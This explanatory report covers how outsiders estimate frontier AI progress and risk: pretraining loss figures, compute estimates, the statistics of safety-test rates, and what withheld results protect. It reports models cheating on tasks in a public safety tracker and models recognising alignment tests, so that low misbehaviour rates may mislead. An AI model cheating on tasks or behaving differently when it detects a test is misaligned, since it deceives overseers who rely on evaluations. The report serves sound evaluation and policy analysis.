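
loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If it gave three tokens probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20%, its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 1.61) / 3, or about 0.80. A perfect predictor would score zero. This loss is also called log-perplexity.

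Companies usually treat pretraining loss figures as closely guarded trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, but OpenAI published its own in November 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of company code excluded from their training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but it wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on loss.

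Two days later METR used the figures to calculate how much progress had sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, plotted the loss of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

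OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss would take more than three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.69 at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

The sevenfold figure is less certain than it looks, because dividing by a number as small as 0.022 makes the ratio very sensitive to the early models. If the true early rate were 0.030 a year, the ratio would be about 5, and at 0.015 it would be about 10. The early decline was also uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. METR's early line averages this sharp fall and long plateau, so 2026 looks less unusual compared with 2022 and 2023 than with 2024 and 2025.

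Mowshowitz also reports a concern that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer cuts a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss per token is 0.91, for a total of 910. If the new one cuts the same file into 950 tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of about 0.96. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden some real progress in 2024. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 if OpenAI has kept the same tokenizer since. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but points out that OpenAI's test sample is small.

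Outsiders can learn even less about the cause from the calculation. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong argues that the fall matches what was already public, namely that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research at once. OpenAI likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and only partly to AI automating the work. If this is right, much of the 2026 fall is OpenAI catching up, and the rate may not last.

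Outsiders also cannot check the 13 losses, because they cannot see the code that OpenAI used as a test. Microsoft used the code with OpenAI's permission and reported a loss of 0.819 for its own MAI-2 Base model. That result lets readers compare the two companies' models, but it does not show whether OpenAI's figures are correct.

### Why loss does not reveal capability

On 4 December, Anthropic published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. IT之家 reports the figures Kaplan used to compare OpenAI's models.

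| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

An outsider who knew only the losses would pick GPT-4.5 as the most capable of the four models and would miss the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3. So a sevenfold acceleration in loss doesn't mean models are gaining abilities seven times as fast. Loss also cannot fall below some unknown floor, since nobody can predict every line of code. OpenAI expects that near the floor, small reductions in loss will bring larger gains in intelligence.

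### Estimating training compute

Many developers no longer say how much computing power they used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it for hundreds of models, either from a model's size and training data or from the chips and time used, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains. For a typical language model, the first method is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10^24 operations.

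The second method works when someone leaks hardware details. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that, according to leaked data, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. Each chip can perform up to 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second. If training achieved 35% of that speed, it took about 2.2 × 10^25 operations. The 35% is a guess, and a range of 25% to 50% would give a total of 1.6 to 3.2 × 10^25.

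Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels each estimate by its likely error, and the company's *Changelog* says the labels now represent 90% confidence intervals. The last column applies these intervals to an estimate of 3 × 10^25.

| Label | Accurate within a factor of | Range for an estimate of 3 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 1 × 10^25 to 9 × 10^25 |
| Likely | 10 | 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^26 |
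| Speculative | 30 | 1 × 10^24 to 9 × 10^26 |

These errors matter because the California and New York laws apply above 10^26 operations, and only the "Confident" estimate would put this model below that threshold with reasonable certainty.

Developers occasionally release enough to check outsiders' estimates. Willison (2025) reproduces a correction in which a writer reported that Anthropic had said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Kaplan has since disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, some much less. Epoch AI was right in 2025 when it made the surprising estimate that GPT-5 had used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI's loss figures fit that estimate, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than the later GPT-5.2.

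### Running a new test

Outsiders can also test a developer's product themselves. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public website with results from its own safety tests. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated on its task in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%.

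If each rate came from 1,000 independent runs, the standard error of Fable's rate would be √(0.041 × 0.959 / 1,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate would probably be between 2.9% and 5.3%. The gap between Fable and Gemini would be much too large to be due to chance.

But 40 runs of each of 25 scenarios are less informative than one run of each of 1,000 scenarios. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have a cheating rate of 4%, and running each scenario another thousand times would add no information about how it behaves in other scenarios. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, the standard error is √(1 + 39ρ) times what it would be with 1,000 separate scenarios.

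| Correlation between runs of a scenario | Standard error of a 4.1% rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 points |
| 0.1 | 1.4 points |
| 0.3 | 2.2 points |
| 1 | 4.0 points |

With a correlation of just 0.1, the gap between Fable and Gemini could plausibly be due to chance, although the comparison is more reliable if the same scenarios tend to trigger the behavior in both models. Grok's rate would still stand out. A tester with 1,000 runs would do better to write 100 scenarios and run each ten times, which would cut the standard error to about 0.9 points at the same correlation.

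A low rate can also mean that a model recognised the test. METR's *Notes* describe a November 2026 study of 19 alignment tests, which check for misbehaviour, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. Developers face this problem too, but unlike a company that only buys access, they can look inside the model and suppress its signs of recognition, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

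### When outsiders get a different answer

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and found that it solved about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different set of problems, so both scores could be correct, although only the lower one described what customers could buy.

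Outsiders without METR's access also came close to its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers. Anthropic then reported in August that its research as a whole had sped up by less than a factor of 2. Both claims can be true, because faster individuals do not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Kwa's calculation was a reason to question the August report, but METR needed inside data to go further.

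The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the doubling was visible without internal data. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast on Epoch AI's public index in late 2025. Mowshowitz had argued that the public models alone could also fit a single jump, and there are too few of them to settle the matter. nostalgebraist and METR disagree more seriously about the cause. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research, whereas nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning for reasoning about a year after OpenAI did. Anthropic redacted METR's best evidence on this point.

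Partial disclosure can reveal more than a developer intends. METR's chart identified Anthropic's internal models only by labels such as "Model 4". *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong thread, tries to work out what they are. Two of them share dates with public models, so the commenter guesses that they are different versions of the same pretrained models, though nobody outside Anthropic can confirm this. The versions differ by about 1.65 points, or three weeks of progress, on an index that rises by 29 points a year.

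### What outsiders cannot test

Outsiders cannot test a model until they have access to it, so they can never test one that a company only ever uses internally. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's chief executive said the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Governments can also delay access. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* reports that the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 publicly yet, and that officials would approve customers one by one during a preview.

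Paid access also gives misleadingly low results for dangerous abilities, because the developer has trained the product to refuse hazardous requests. Suppose a model could correctly answer 60% of a set of hazardous questions but refuses three-quarters of them. An outsider would measure 15%, while the developer could test a version without safety training and measure 60%. The outsider could raise the score by finding ways around the refusals, but could never be sure how much ability was still hidden. If the weights are downloadable, a skilled tester can retrain the model to stop refusing.

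Data on how a company uses AI internally comes only from the company. Naam could compare benchmark forecasts with real work at OpenAI and Google because both had published data on that work, but largely had to leave out Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail. Outsiders cannot check development schedules either. When Anthropic announced in November that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date or would see when training began.

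Other tests are possible but expensive. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with budgets of up to $10,000 per run. METR checked the apparent gains from two of the models and found that they were noise. Some tests need experts to mark the answers. Software can check in seconds whether an AI system's code passes a set of tests, but METR needed the maintainers of real projects to judge whether they would accept the code, and they would have rejected about half of the code that passed. A trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology needs participants, supervision and a safe laboratory, and may take months.

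### What withholding each result achieves

| Withheld result | Effect on outside experts |
|---|---|
| Released model's score on a public test | Raises their costs slightly, because they can rerun it |
| Released model's score on a private test | Keeps the exact score from them, but they can write a similar test |
| Dangerous abilities of a closed model | Keeps the full result from them, because refusals hide some of the ability |
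| Dangerous abilities of a downloadable model | Raises their costs, and laboratory work can make those costs very high |
| Unreleased model's scores | Delays them until release, or keeps the scores from them if the company never releases it |
| Training compute | Raises their costs and leaves them with an error of 3 to 30 times |
| Pretraining loss | Keeps it from them, unless they can download the pretrained model and test it on other text |
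| Internal use and the causes of faster research | Keeps most of it from them |

The SEC's argument that experts can estimate a withheld figure therefore applies well to the general abilities of released models. But it fails for much of what people most want to know about AI risk, including the abilities of internal models and how much AI is speeding up its own development.

### Who can afford to find out?

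Rival developers have the money, staff and computing power to run almost any test on a released model, so hiding its scores from them achieves little. Nonprofits can run many of the same tests, but often with help from the companies they are testing, such as the free model access METR receives. METR also has only about 30 staff, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. Journalists, legislators and small businesses mostly depend on what these groups publish. A free tracker such as Gray Swan's helps them much as SRISK, the public estimate of banks' capital needs, helps depositors who cannot analyse a bank's accounts.

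People who want to cause harm may need less money than evaluators, because they don't need an accurate average. If a model succeeds at a type of cyberattack in 5% of attempts, an evaluator would need about 475 independent attempts to measure that rate to within two percentage points. An attacker who makes 60 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, and usually knows at once when an attack has worked. At $1,000 for each Firefox version, even a small criminal group could afford to repeat Epoch AI's test. If the group ran downloaded weights on its own computers, the developer would not see the activity.

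Withholding a hacking score from a group that can reproduce it protects very little. Biology is different because a beginner cannot easily tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. If experts graded the instructions and published a high score, the beginner would learn something that otherwise takes a laboratory or specialist knowledge to find out. The score would not supply the instructions, but it could make someone more willing to trust them.

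Today's withheld results will become cheaper for outsiders to reproduce. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any other transformative technology. As models get cheaper, more journalists, academics and criminals will be able to repeat this year's tests next year. Tests of the newest models may stay expensive, because evaluators keep giving them longer tasks and the experts who mark the answers do not get cheaper at the same rate.
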